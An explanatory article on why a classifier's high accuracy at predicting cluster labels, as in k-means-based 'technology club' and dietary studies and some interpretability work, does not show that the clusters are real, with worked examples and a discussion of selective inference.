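# Validity of cluster-then-predict pipelines in interpretability research

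## What a cluster-then-predict pipeline does and what it is taken to show

A cluster-then-predict pipeline uses a clustering algorithm to sort unlabelled data into groups, then trains a classifier to predict each item's group. Economists have run such pipelines on data about countries. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, apply closely related methods to the networks' internal numbers. Part of the appeal is that the classifier's accuracy can be measured, while the clustering has no correct labels to be checked against. An accuracy of 99% can therefore look like confirmation of the clustering. Researchers mean several different things by a group, and what the accuracy confirms depends on which meaning they use.

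### Clustering eight points

Eight points in a plane are at the corners of two small squares, one with corners (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), and the other with corners (6,6), (6,7), (7,6) and (7,7). Anyone who plots the points sees two clumps, but a clustering algorithm has to find them from the coordinates alone.

The most widely used algorithm, k-means, requires the user to fix k, the number of groups, beforehand. It then looks for k centres that make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, writes this total, the sum of squared errors, as

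SSE(X, C) = Σ_{x∈X} min_{c∈C} ‖x − c‖²

where X is the data and C the set of centres. Finding the best centres is computationally hard, so the standard procedure settles for repeated improvement. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the centroid (the mean) of the points it has just received, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose k is 2 and the two centres start, rather badly, at (1,1) and (1,2). In the first round the centre at (1,2) collects six of the eight points, including the whole far square. Its centroid lands near (4.8, 5), which is now too far away to hold on to (1,2) and (2,2), and in the second round those two points switch. The centres come to rest at (1.5, 1.5) and (6.5, 6.5), with an SSE of 4.

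The clustering labels the eight points and also divides the whole plane in two along the line x + y = 8. Each side is a Voronoi cell, the region closer to one centre than to any other. A new point at (3,4), in the empty space between the squares, falls on the lower side and gets that side's label.

When k is set to 3, the algorithm keeps one square whole and splits the other into two pairs, which lowers the SSE from 4 to 3. There are four equally good ways to do this. The algorithm always returns exactly k clusters, which Schubert says gives "a (false) suggestion of success".

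Hierarchical clustering avoids fixing k at the start. In Ward's method, as Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, describe it, every point begins as its own cluster, and each step merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the within-cluster sum of squares. For clusters of a and b points with centroids p and q, the addition is

ab/(a + b) × ‖p − q‖²

With n points the procedure takes n − 1 merges, so the eight points here take seven. Four merges join neighbouring corners at a cost of 0.5 each, two complete the squares at a cost of 1 each, and the last joins the squares at a cost of 100. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the sequence. Cutting it just below the last merge gives two clusters, but a user can cut it anywhere and get any number from one to eight.

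### Choosing k

For the eight points, the SSE is 104 with one centre, 4 with two, 3 with three and 2 with four, so a plot of SSE against k drops steeply and then bends at 2. Many analysts choose k by looking for this bend, which they call the elbow. Schubert objects that the curve falls for any data, since an extra centre can always reduce the error. On his toy data sets, the plots looked much the same for three clear clusters, for points spread uniformly and for a single bell-shaped cloud.

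Other criteria do better but give different answers. Schubert generated one data set from 25 blobs, some of which touch. His measure of error reduction improved most at k = 8, where the clusters matched the broad layout, and last improved at k = 25. Several distance-based criteria gave 21 clusters because they left touching blobs joined. One of these, the silhouette, compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. On the uniform data, the silhouette gave four clusters.

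Schubert says a criterion for choosing the number of clusters, k, should be able to select k = 1 when the data hold no meaningful clusters. Toffalini (2022) reviewed 191 studies from 2016 to 2020 that clustered human participants, and none concluded that its participants formed a single cluster. The median sample was 322 people, and the median number of clusters was three. People may fall into distinct types on everything these studies measured, but selective publication or methods that rarely return k = 1 would produce the same pattern.

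### Predicting the labels

A classifier is an algorithm that uses labelled examples to learn a rule for labelling others. To test whether the rule works on new examples, researchers hold some data out of training and report held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on those data. In the toy example, a decision tree, which is a classifier built from yes-or-no questions about single features, could train on three points from each square and learn to separate them by whether x is below 4. It would then label the two remaining points correctly, for a held-out accuracy of 100%.

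In a cluster-then-predict pipeline, a clustering algorithm computes labels from a set of features, and a classifier then predicts those labels from the same features. In ordinary classification, the labels come from a separate source. For example, a pathologist diagnoses a tumour, and accuracy measures how well a blood test predicts the diagnosis.

The same arrangement applies to neural networks. For every input, a network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a vector, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A person usually chooses the property, but in some work on concept discovery in language models, a clustering algorithm supplies it.

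The pipeline has three steps: clustering the data, training a classifier on the cluster labels, and interpreting the classifier's accuracy. Software does the first two, but the researcher does the third, and the dispute is about that interpretation. *Evaluation of technology clubs by clustering* (Andres, Otero and Amavilah, 2021) describes how one version of the pipeline has been used in the economics of "technology clubs", groups of countries at a similar technological level. For example, De la Paz Marín and colleagues (2015) clustered 54 high-income countries into four groups, from "advanced" to "early stage", and then trained three classifiers to validate the groups. Castellacci and Archibugi (2008) used a logistic regression that assigned every country correctly in some of their clubs.

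Andres and colleagues say this literature incorrectly assumes that a classifier will predict cluster labels well if the clusters reflect a true structure in the data. As worded, the assumption is mostly sound, because labels from well-separated groups are usually easy to predict. But the validation depends on the converse, that good prediction indicates true structure. The converse failed in their simulations, where tuned neural networks recovered k-means labels almost perfectly from data with no groups.

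### Four claims behind one number

A researcher who reports 99% accuracy on cluster labels may have any of four things in mind.

- The prediction claim: a classifier can recover the cluster labels from the features.
- The existence claim: the data contain separate groups, which were there before anyone ran the algorithm.
- The number claim: k is the true number of those groups.
- The use claim: the groups matter to the system under study. A country's club affects how it grows, say, or a neural network's output depends on which group its activations fall into.

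Held-out accuracy directly tests only the prediction claim, and the other claims have to be inferred. In the toy example with k = 2, the prediction, existence and number claims all hold, because the labels are predictable, a wide gap separates the squares, and anyone would count two clusters. With k = 3, the existence claim still holds but the number claim is false, and accuracy can be just as high. If the algorithm has split the lower square down the middle, the questions "is x below 1.5?" and "is x below 4?" recover all three labels without error. The example can't test the use claim, because its eight points don't belong to any system.

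### Assigning new points and validating old clusters

Training a classifier on cluster labels can still be useful. For example, a marketing department that has sorted last year's customers into segments can use a classifier to assign new customers to them. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, describe this as transferring a clustering to new data. They generally advise using a classifier that follows the clustering algorithm's own assignment rule as closely as possible. For k-means, this is a nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest centre. High accuracy here means that the classifier reproduces the clustering's assignments, which may be all the department needs, even if the segments only divide up a continuum.

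Describing a partition is equally unproblematic. Andres and colleagues recommend decision trees for this because a short series of thresholds is easier to read than a table of centroids, and an accurate tree has boundaries close to those of the original clusters.

A researcher who uses accuracy for validation offers it as a reason to believe in the clusters, and so needs at least the existence claim. The two uses are easy to confuse because the computation can be identical. Castellacci (2008) trained his trees on country clubs both to "check the robustness" of the clustering and to find the threshold values that decide a country's membership. Accuracy is the right measure for the thresholds, but the robustness check also needs an argument that connects the accuracy to real groups, which high accuracy alone does not supply.

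In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) suggest a more careful variant. They cluster the training and test data separately, fit a classifier to the training labels, and measure how far its predictions on the test data agree with the test clusters. Because the test labels come from a fresh run of the clustering algorithm, the comparison can expose a partition that fails to recur. They call recurrence on new observations "generalizability", which is a weaker claim than the existence claim.

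### What would make a cluster true

Textbooks tend to define a cluster as a group whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. *How to Achieve the Intended Aim of Deep Clustering Now* (2026) quotes several such definitions and points out that they fail for elongated groups, where two members at opposite ends may each be more like a member of another cluster than like each other. Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that no single definition could work, because people cluster for different purposes. He separates "realist" aims, where the researcher hopes to discover a grouping that exists independently of the analysis, from "constructive" aims, where the researcher wants to split the data for some practical purpose whether or not real differences divide the parts. He adds that the distinction is blurred, since even a realist has to decide what counts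 as real.

Four meanings of "true cluster" matter for the pipeline. A true cluster may be a dense region of points surrounded by sparser space. It may be a mixture component, one of several probability distributions that together generated the data. It may be a compact group, whose members all lie close to their centroid. Or it may be a useful summary, which is good if it serves its purpose. Purposes can differ widely, for example in medicine. In *What do we mean when we say we are clustering multimorbidity?*, Seth, Lone and colleagues (2025) observe that some studies of patients with several diseases cluster the patients and others cluster the diseases, often without acknowledging the choice. They propose that the purpose of the analysis should determine which to cluster.

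These meanings can give different clusters for the same data. Hennig constructs a distribution in the plane from five Gaussian (bell-shaped) components. It has only four density peaks, because two components share a centre, and at a suitable density cut-off it has only three separate regions of high density. Five, four and three are each the correct number of clusters under a different meaning. The best partition into five compact groups does not match the five components.

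The prediction claim does not depend on any of these meanings. It holds for any partition with a learnable rule, including one that splits a uniform cloud of points through the middle.

Most readers will take the claim that the clusters exist to mean that there are separate groups with empty or thinly populated space between them. The other meanings of "cluster" do not guarantee such gaps. Two Gaussian components can lie so close together that their mixture has a single peak. Compact groups can touch, and k-means is prone to producing such groups because, as Hennig (2015) notes in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, it is usually better at keeping distances within clusters small than at finding gaps between them. A researcher who intends a weaker sense of "exist" has to state it, since readers cannot infer it from the accuracy figure.

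A claim about the number of clusters cannot be tested until someone has defined what counts as a cluster. Hennig argues in his handbook chapter that supposedly objective criteria for choosing k implicitly define a true number rather than estimate one. *Absolute indices for determining compactness, separability and number of clusters* (2025) is an example. It scores each candidate partition for compactness and separability, and takes the number with the best balance between the two as the "true" one. That is a reasonable rule for choosing k, but a different weighting could give a different "true" number. If clusters are defined as Gaussian mixture components, one can try to estimate how many there are, but real data never follow such a mixture exactly. Hennig points out that a statistically consistent criterion will therefore keep adding components without limit as the data set grows. If clusters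 are compact groups in the k-means sense, k is part of the definition and cannot be inferred from the data.

No arrangement of points can establish the use claim. Hennig gives the example of sex and an attitude survey: male and female are meaningful categories of people, yet the answers of men and women may not differ significantly, let alone form two clusters. Similarly, a neural network might respond differently above and below some value of a quantity that varies smoothly across its inputs, even though no gap marks that value. It might also respond the same way on both sides of a wide gap in its own activations. To learn which partition a network uses, a researcher has to go beyond the clustered points, for example by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

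## Why a classifier can recover cluster labels when there are no clusters

A classifier can almost certainly predict k-means labels, because a point's features completely determine its label once the centres are fixed. Blood tests do not determine a diagnosis in this way, since two patients with identical results can have different diagnoses. The classifier only has to be able to express the rule that maps features to labels, and for k-means a very simple classifier can.

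### The k-means rule in linear form

k-means labels a point x by its nearest centre. For a centre c_j, the squared distance expands to

‖x − c_j‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 c_j·x + ‖c_j‖²

Here c_j·x is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so it has no effect on which centre is nearest. Without it, and after division by −2, the nearest centre is the one with the largest score

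s_j(x) = c_j·x − ‖c_j‖²/2

Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A linear classifier also computes one such score per class and picks the largest. If its weights for class j are the coordinates of the centre c_j and its constant is −‖c_j‖²/2, it gives every point in the space the same label as k-means does.

In the earlier example with two squares, the centres ended at (1.5, 1.5) and (6.5, 6.5). The two scores for a point (x, y) are 1.5x + 1.5y − 2.25 and 6.5x + 6.5y − 42.25. They are equal where x + y = 8, which is the border between the k-means clusters. The point (3, 4) scores 8.25 for the lower square and 3.25 for the upper one, so the linear classifier also puts it with the lower square.

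The derivation uses only the positions of the centres, so it holds whether the border between two cells runs through an empty gap or through the densest part of the data. A researcher could scatter the centres at random, label each point by its nearest centre, and train a linear classifier on the result. The classifier could reproduce all the labels even though they would be meaningless.

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, put the same fact to practical use. They wanted to explain which input features put a point in its cluster, and good explanation tools already existed for neural networks, so they rewrote k-means as a neural network. For cluster 1, say, the first layer computes one number for each rival cluster j:

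2(c_1 − c_j)·x + ‖c_j‖² − ‖c_1‖²

This is twice the difference between the scores s_1 and s_j, and it is positive when x is closer to centre 1. The second layer computes a smoothed minimum of these numbers. If the smallest is positive, x belongs to cluster 1. The centres supply the network's weights, so it needs no training. When k-means has been run on a deep network's activations, the same two layers go on top of that network.

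A classifier that can express the rule still has to learn it from a finite sample, so the learned border is always slightly out of place. The classifier mislabels the points that lie between the learned border and the true one. A wide gap between clusters helps a little because no points lie in that region, but even without a gap there can be very few.

### One bell curve, two clusters

If a single measurement follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its values form one group by any ordinary standard, because the density is highest at 0 and keeps falling on both sides.

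Now run k-means with k = 2. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points for Univariate Distributions*, give a formula for the best two centres of a density f that is symmetric around 0. They lie at plus and minus

2 ∫₀^∞ x f(x) dx

which is the mean of the upper half of the distribution. For the standard normal it equals √(2/π), or about 0.798. The border lies midway between the centres, at 0.

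The average squared distance from the overall mean is 1. Within the upper half, the average squared distance from the centre, 0.798, is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, and by symmetry the same is true of the lower half. The split therefore explains 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. But there is no gap between the halves. The boundary runs through the densest point of the distribution, where the density is about 37% higher than at the two centres. An analyst who saw that two clusters explain 64% of the variance, and that a single threshold predicts their labels perfectly, might well conclude that the data contain two types.

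The border is also easy to learn. If a classifier trained on 1,000 points puts its threshold halfway between the two closest points with different labels, it will mislabel about one in 2,000 new points.

With k = 3, the centres move to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the borders lie at ±0.61, and the explained variance rises to 81%. A linear classifier can also separate these three clusters, because it can give the middle cluster a constant score of 0 and each outer cluster a score that exceeds 0 only beyond the border on its side.

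In more dimensions the split explains less. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, prove that the best division of one Gaussian cloud into two leaves a fraction

1 − (2/π) × λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

of the variance unexplained, where λ₁ is the variance along the longest axis of the cloud and the sum runs over all d axes. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) derives the same expression. In a perfectly round cloud with ten dimensions, the split explains only 6.4%. Someone who looked at explained variance would probably reject these two clusters. Someone who looked at classifier accuracy would still see a figure near 100%, given enough data, because the border is as flat as before.

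Clustering software can report several clusters in data that has no groups, even when the analyst does not require more than one. The blog post *Magical clusters* generates 1,000 points with two correlated variables and no groups. It then fits a mixture model whose components are all round and equally wide, and the software selects eight components. A single round component fits an elongated cloud badly, so the model covers the cloud with several. The borders between these components are flat, as in k-means, so a linear classifier could recover these eight labels too.

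### Real groups, wrong clusters

A classifier can learn the labels just as well when groups do exist but k-means gets them wrong. Suppose points on a line form three groups with equal numbers of points, each 1 unit wide, centred on 0, 4 and 10.

With k = 2, k-means merges the groups at 0 and 4. Its centres are then at 2 and 10, and the border between them is at 6, where there are no points, so almost any classifier will score 100%. With k = 4, k-means keeps two of the groups whole and splits the third in half. The border inside the third group runs through data points, but a classifier can still learn it from a modest sample.

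Even with the correct number of clusters, k = 3, k-means can return the wrong clusters, because it only improves on its starting position. If two centres start inside the group at 10 and the third starts well to the left, they settle at 2, 9.75 and 10.25. This merges two groups and splits the group at 10, but neither of the algorithm's two steps can reduce the error further. A classifier can predict the resulting labels as easily as in the other cases. Andres and colleagues illustrate this failure with 500 points from four Gaussians in a plane.

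### The country studies

The economists whom Andres and colleagues criticise wanted to know whether countries fall into clubs that catch up with the technological frontier at different speeds or not at all.

Castellacci (2008), in *Technology Clubs, Technology Gaps and Growth Trajectories*, described 149 countries by their literacy rate and number of scientific articles per million people. He used hierarchical clustering and then a classification tree to sort them into three clubs. In 1990, about 50 "marginalized" countries had literacy rates below 66%. Among the rest, nearly 90 "followers" published fewer than 340 articles per million people, and fewer than 20 "advanced" countries published more.

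These thresholds describe the clubs well but are weaker evidence that the clubs exist. Castellacci reports that both variables have skewed distributions. Such a distribution can have one peak and a long tail, and two cuts will divide it into three parts as easily as they would separate three groups. He also repeated the analysis for 2000 and found nearly the same thresholds, 70% and 346 articles. That is some evidence of stability, but national literacy and research output change slowly, so an arbitrary partition of the countries would probably have recurred too.

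Castellacci and Archibugi (2008), in *The technology clubs*, used a longer version of the procedure on 131 countries. They reduced eight indicators, including patents and telephone lines, to two underlying factors and clustered the countries on those. Then they fitted a multinomial logit model, a linear classifier with one score per class, to assess the "statistical precision" of the resulting clubs. They took the result as "basic support" for the validity of their classification.

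In *Classification of countries progress toward a knowledge economy based on machine learning*, De la Paz Marín and colleagues validated their clusters with classifiers, which they also planned to use to detect countries that moved up or down between years. The criticism does not apply to this second use because it only involves assigning countries to existing clusters.

Andres and colleagues could not trace where the practice began. They worry about it partly because governments may base policy on a country's club, and a misplaced country may get the wrong policy. Their theoretical objection is that a classifier searches for borders that separate the classes, and a clustering algorithm has already drawn borders that separate its clusters perfectly, however bad the clusters are. The accuracy therefore measures the power of the classifier, or the analyst's skill in configuring it.

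### Near-perfect accuracy on random data

Andres and colleagues (*Applied Economics*, 2021) ran two sets of simulations to demonstrate the objection. In the first, they filled a space of 5 to 15 dimensions with uniformly distributed random points, so that the data had no groups. They generated 100 data sets at each of seven sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. On every data set, they ran k-means with a random k from 3 to 6, then trained four classifiers to predict the cluster labels: a decision tree and a neural network with default settings, and a tuned version of each. The tuned settings were the same for every data set.

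In the second set, the points came from 3 to 6 Gaussians of equal weight, and k always differed from the number of Gaussians. The table gives the range of mean accuracies across the seven sample sizes.

| Classifier | Uniform data, no groups | Gaussian groups, wrong k |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, tuned | 98.8–99.7% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Decision tree, tuned | 90.1–94.1% | 94.6–98.0% |
| Decision tree, default | 75.5–81.4% | 88.6–91.5% |
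| Neural network, default | 71.3–74.4% | 82.0–84.8% |

In the preprint, the caption for the table of Gaussian results wrongly describes the data as uniform. The surrounding text makes clear that they are Gaussian.

The tuned network recovered almost every label from data without groups, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs never exceeded 1.6 percentage points. Using the wrong k did not lower its accuracy. Every classifier scored higher on the Gaussian data, which had groups, probably because some of the borders fell in sparse regions. But tuning had a larger effect than groups did. It raised the network's accuracy on uniform data by 25 to 28 points, while groups raised the untuned network's accuracy by 9 to 11. Tuning also had the larger effect for the tree, though only by 2 to 4 points.

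At every sample size, the tuned tree scored higher on data with no groups than the default tree did on data with groups. This is a problem for anyone who uses trees to validate clusters, because a reader who knows only that a tree scored 91% cannot tell whether the data had groups.

The default network scored only 71.3–74.4% on uniform data, although a linear classifier with the right weights would have scored 100% on the same labels. The shortfall therefore came from the network, not from the clusters.

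The preprint describes no held-out data for its simulations, so the networks may have memorised some of the labels. The tuned network's slight decline from 99.7% at 100 points to 98.8% at 10,000 would fit this, since 100 points are easier to memorise. Memorisation would not change the conclusion, because the linear form of the k-means rule applies to new points too. The simulations also lack a condition in which k matched the number of Gaussians, so they don't directly test whether correct clusters score higher than wrong ones. The tuned network's accuracy was already so high that correct clusters could hardly have raised it.

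Andres and colleagues recommend replacing the classifier check with mixture models and the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra components. However, the eight groups in *Magical clusters* came from that same criterion.

Another gap is that the simulations used only k-means, while all three of the criticised country studies above used hierarchical clustering.

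### How the shape of the borders affects accuracy

Accuracy depends on whether a classifier can draw borders of the same shape as the clustering algorithm's. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so all its cuts run parallel to the axes. Suppose points fill a square evenly. The best division into two k-means clusters cuts the square in half parallel to a side, and a tree can copy it with a single cut. If the labels instead divide the square along a diagonal, a single cut gets 75% of the points right. More cuts can approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A staircase of m equal steps mislabels 1/(4m) of the points, so the tree needs 25 steps to reach 99% accuracy. The data have no groups in either case, and a linear classifier can score 100% on both. This mismatch in border shape probably explains why even the tuned tree in the simulations stayed well below the tuned network.

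Ward's hierarchical method does not assign each point to the nearest centroid, and it never undoes a merge, so a point can end up closer to another cluster's centroid than to its own. Take ten points at 0, one at 4, one at 7 and ten at 10. Once the identical points have merged, the method joins 4 and 7, because this merge adds the least to the within-cluster sum of squares (4.5). It then joins that pair to the points at 10, which adds 33.75, because joining it to the points at 0 would add about 50. The two remaining clusters have centroids at 0 and 9.25, and the point at 4 belongs to the second although it is closer to the first. A nearest-centroid classifier therefore mislabels this point, while a classifier that learns a threshold between 0 and 4 labels all 22 points correctly.

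In more dimensions, the borders between Ward clusters can bend, so the proof that a linear classifier can copy the labels exactly no longer applies. But Ward's method still tends to produce compact groups, and a flexible classifier can often follow a bent border closely. The method also divides any data into groups, even uniform data. The objection to the country studies therefore probably holds, although it rests on this argument and not on a direct test.

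Density-based clustering makes a larger difference. DBSCAN, a widely used method of this kind, joins points that have many close neighbours and leaves isolated points unassigned. The user decides what counts as close, and the number of clusters follows from the data. On a uniform cloud, a sensible setting gives one cluster, which leaves a classifier nothing to predict, but a poor setting can still turn chance clumps into clusters. When the method finds several clusters at a sensible setting, sparser regions separate them. This is evidence of real groups, which k-means labels do not provide. The classifier's accuracy adds nothing to this evidence, which comes from the clustering step.

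Accuracy can also be low when the groups are real. If 500 points form a tight blob at the centre of a wide, thin ring of 500 others, DBSCAN can find both groups, but the best straight border gets only about 75% of the labels right. A more flexible classifier could separate them perfectly. Kauffmann and colleagues show that kernel k-means, a variant that can produce curved clusters, also has an exact neural-network form, with four layers instead of two. A network can therefore reproduce curved borders too, whether or not they follow a gap in the data.

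### Using accuracy to check a description

High accuracy does show that the classifier reproduces the partition on data like the data it was evaluated on. If the classifier is a small decision tree, the partition also has a short description in the original units, such as "literacy below 66%".

Checking the accuracy of such a description can miss serious errors. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues construct a data set with 500 points close to (−2, 0), another 500 close to (2, 0), and two outliers far above them at (−2, v) and (2, v). The best three k-means clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers. ID3, a standard algorithm for growing trees, first cuts between the large groups because that cut removes the most uncertainty about the labels. This also separates the outliers. A tree with three leaves has only one cut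 left, so one outlier has to share a leaf with a large group.

That tree mislabels one point in 1,002, an accuracy of 99.9%. But the misplaced outlier's squared distance from its new centroid grows without limit as v grows, so the tree's clusters can be arbitrarily worse than the originals on the error that k-means minimises.

Dasgupta and colleagues propose growing the tree differently, choosing each cut to separate as few points as possible from their original centres. With two clusters, the best single threshold has at most four times the optimal k-means error. For larger k, they guarantee an error within a factor of order k² of the optimum. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) improves this factor to order k ln ln k, but on some data sets every tree with one leaf per cluster has an error at least of order k times the optimum. An analyst who describes clusters with a tree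 should therefore report the tree's squared error alongside its accuracy.

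## Why held-out accuracy and significance tests do not repair the inference

Researchers usually use held-out data, permutation tests or significance tests for differences between groups to guard against misleading accuracy figures. Statisticians developed these methods for labels that come from outside the data, such as a diagnosis. With cluster labels, all of them can give excellent results even when the data contain no groups.

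### Held-out testing

Held-out testing detects memorisation. A network that has only stored its training labels will do badly on new points, so a high held-out score shows that it has learned a rule. When the labels come from clustering, we already know that a rule exists, because the clustering algorithm supplied one.

A researcher can cluster the whole data set and then set some of the labelled points aside for testing, or cluster only the training half and give each test point the label of the nearest centre. In both designs, a test point gets its label from its own features, through the same rule that labelled the training points, even though the test points in the second design have no influence on the centres. The held-out score therefore measures only how closely the classifier reproduces the borders between clusters.

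In the earlier example of one bell curve cut in two at 0, a small error in copying the border barely lowers held-out accuracy. If the classifier's threshold is 0.02, it mislabels only the points between 0 and 0.02. The density there is about 0.4, so these points make up about 0.8% of the data, and held-out accuracy is 99.2%. In the second design, k-means on the training half might place the border at 0.05, but the test labels would be based on the same border, so the shift would not lower accuracy. The researcher would have to cluster the test half separately to notice it.

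### Four dietary patterns in a British survey

Yu and Chiu (2026) used the first design in *An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery*. They described each of 2,146 adults from a national survey with 25 features, such as fibre and free sugars per 1,000 kilocalories. They ran k-means on the whole sample with k = 4 and named the clusters after their typical diets, for example "high free-sugar snacks and sugary drinks". Then they held out 20% of the participants and trained three classifiers on the rest to predict the cluster labels.

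Logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached a held-out accuracy of 0.963, or about 16 errors among 430 people. XGBoost and random forest, which both combine many decision trees, reached 0.921 and 0.888.

Yu and Chiu call the classifier a surrogate that helps to explain the clusters, acknowledge that the procedure can look circular, and say that the clusters are not sharply separated natural classes. They still take the scores to suggest that the cluster structure was "highly reproducible" and largely separable by linear combinations of the features. They also call the linear model's strong performance informative, but it mainly reflects the use of k-means, whose flat cluster boundaries usually suit a linear classifier better than trees. The same ranking of classifiers would be unsurprising even if British diets formed a single continuum.

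The study's other checks test more directly whether the clusters exist, and their results are much less favourable. The silhouette was 0.072 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the average participant was barely closer to their own cluster than to the next one. Yu and Chiu measured stability with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.948 when they changed the random starting points, but 0.676 when they resampled the participants. Agreement with the main solution fell to 0.438 when they clustered on the nutrient features alone, and to 0.244 on the food groups alone.

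Yu and Chiu chose k = 4 because it gave more distinct dietary profiles, although the silhouette and both stability scores were higher with k = 3. Their choice is reasonable for a useful summary, which is mostly how they present the clusters, but it is not evidence that there are four dietary types.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares a classifier's accuracy with the accuracy it would reach if the labels were unrelated to the features. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier and records its accuracy, perhaps 999 times. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 accuracies, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

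If the labels are diagnoses and the features are blood tests, the null hypothesis is that the two are independent, and it may well be true. For cluster labels, the same null hypothesis is false because the algorithm computed the labels from the features. On the bell curve, accuracy is more than 99% with the original labels and about 50% with shuffled ones. The p-value is then 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 shuffles, and more shuffles would make it smaller.

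A permutation test can provide evidence about the groups only if the researcher permutes the data before clustering and reclusters each permuted data set.

### Testing for a difference between clusters

Another common check is to test whether the clusters have different means. The two halves of the bell curve have means about 1.6 apart. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.60, so the halves differ by about 2.65 within-group standard deviations. With 100 points in each half, the t statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, is

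t = 2.65 / √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 19

For two groups chosen in advance from the same distribution, the absolute value of t exceeds 2 only about 5% of the time. With the k-means groups here, even 20 points would give a t of about 6. The usual reference distribution does not apply because k-means splits the data so that the groups lie far apart.

Biologists often run into this problem when they cluster cells by gene expression and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Seurat, a popular software package, runs such tests but comes with a warning to interpret the p-values cautiously (Chen and Witten 2022, *Selective inference for k-means clustering*). The errors can be extreme. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) used Ward's method to divide 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three clusters. A standard test gave p < 10⁻³⁰⁷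 for every pair of clusters.

Gao and colleagues simulated data with no groups and found that p-values were far too small even when they clustered one half of the sample and ran the test on the other. They labelled each point in the test half according to its three nearest points in the clustered half.

In the bell curve example, if the training half puts the border at 0, then 200 fresh points labelled by their side of the border will again have group means near −0.8 and 0.8 and a t of about 19. The split stops the test points from influencing the border, but each one is still assigned to a group by its own value. The t-test then compares points above 0 with points below 0, and the points above 0 have the higher mean in any data set.

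### Selective inference

Selective inference uses the full sample and corrects the reference distribution. It compares the observed difference only with differences from data sets that would have led the researcher to test the same two clusters.

Gao and colleagues assume that each observation is an unknown underlying value plus Gaussian noise. The noise is independent across observations and features and has a single known variance, σ². The underlying values can follow any pattern. The null hypothesis is that the average underlying value is the same in both clusters. On the bell curve, the null hypothesis is true if every point has an underlying value of 0, so that all the spread is noise.

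The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure d, the distance between the two cluster means.
2. Hold everything else fixed: each point's position relative to its own cluster mean, all the points outside the two clusters, and the direction from one mean to the other. This removes the unknown underlying values from the calculation and leaves one quantity, the distance φ, free to vary.
3. Slide the two clusters together and apart, and find the set S of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
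4. Take the distribution that φ would have for groups chosen in advance, restrict it to S, and find the share at or above d.

In symbols,

p = P(φ ≥ d | φ ∈ S)

Without the restriction, φ is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times the length of a vector of q independent standard normal values, where n₁ and n₂ are the cluster sizes and q is the number of features. In one illustration by Gao and colleagues, d was 4 and S contained every distance of 2.8 or more.

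The restriction makes an enormous difference on the bell curve. With 100 points in each half and σ = 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.141. The observed distance of 1.596 is more than 11 standard errors, and an unrestricted test gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁹. But the halves can hardly move closer together without changing the clusters. Among 200 points, the one nearest the border is typically about 0.005 away from it. Each half covers half of any reduction in distance, so that point reaches the border once the distance has shrunk by 0.01. S therefore begins at 1.586, and

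p = P(φ ≥ 1.596) / P(φ ≥ 1.586) ≈ 0.45

A distance of 1.596 is ordinary between two halves that k-means has separated, even though it would be very surprising between two groups chosen in advance.

On the memory T cells, the method gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three real cell types, it gave p-values below 10⁻²⁷ for every pair of clusters. The method can also miss real differences. When Gao and colleagues clustered penguins by bill and flipper length, the two clusters furthest apart contained different species, but their p-value was 0.07. The observed distance was close to the lower end of S, where the test has little power. A large p-value is therefore weak evidence that two clusters belong together.

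Chen and Witten adapted the method to k-means. Many different sequences of assignments can end in the same k-means clusters, which makes S hard to compute. They therefore count only data sets that would reproduce every assignment at every iteration. Each of these conditions is a quadratic inequality in φ, so a computer can solve them all. These extra conditions can reduce power, however. The null hypothesis and the assumptions about the noise stay the same. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to several pairs at once, which is useful because even four clusters make six pairs.

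Real analyses often remove outliers and select features before they cluster, and those steps depend on the data too. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) accounts for them in analyses that combine outlier removal and feature selection with either k-means or DBSCAN. The null hypothesis is that one selected feature has the same average underlying value in both clusters. The p-value is calculated only over data sets that would lead to the same outliers, selected features and cluster labels. The method again assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance, which describes how the noise varies and how it is correlated across features.

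### What counts as noise

A rejection shows that two clusters differ by more than noise and the clustering procedure would explain, but not that there is a gap between them. Suppose the 200 points from the bell curve stay where they are, but the researcher knows that the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Nearly all the spread then reflects real differences between the items. S still begins at 1.586, but the p-value drops from 0.45 to less than 10⁻³⁴, even though the points still have no gap between them.

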